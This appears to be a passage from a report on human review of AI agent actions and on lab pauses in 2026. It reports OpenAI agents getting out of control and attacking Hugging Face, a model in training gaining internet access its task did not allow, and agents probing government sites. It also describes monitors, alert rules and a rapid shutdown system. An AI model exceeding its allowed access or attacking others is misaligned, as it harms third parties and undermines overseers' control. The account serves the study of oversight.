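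But nobody has shown that reviewers do this well, and fewer prompts alone won't be enough, since the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The advice matters most for these developers, because a failure in their systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

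A company that relies on this kind of review could test it by occasionally adding a dangerous step to a proposed change in a copy of its live system. It should use steps that the automated check has missed, because otherwise the reviewer may get credit for catching commands that the software would have blocked anyway.

### OpenAI's decision to pause

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later assessed individual jobs before letting them restart. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, saying it wanted time to meet its standards for monitoring and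 security.

The company still relied on people to respond to alerts. Under rules it described in August, automated monitors send likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is better than any in the FAA's two directives because it tells staff to pause the activity when they are unsure.

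On 20 September, a model in training gained internet access that its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and when it did not, they were confused about what to do. People had noticed the problem in good time, so more training in spotting it would not have helped.

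OpenAI then paused tool-using work on its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to the September incident, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* attributes it to how the company's agents had behaved on US government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said it would not restart until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses.

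The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The models now train on stored copies of web pages and have no access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to test the new barriers. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. If OpenAI had kept the models running and relied on staff to watch them, it might have learned about those flaws from another incident.

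OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough and did not publish a standard they had to meet. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

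The company has since added a system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop working until it recovers.

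Pausing was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Anthropic. OpenAI stopped internal research while customers kept using the models it had already released. Anthropic would have had to withdraw Claude Code, which developers used every day, or allow it only in sandboxes until the automated check was ready. The likely harm also differed, since a bad command in Claude Code usually threatens one user's or company's files, while OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company. But OpenAI's 11-day pause was short compared with the other interim periods described here, and safety did not depend on anyone's attention while the work was stopped.

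By late November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), while employees at both companies were debating whether to stop training more advanced models. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen the company's safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.
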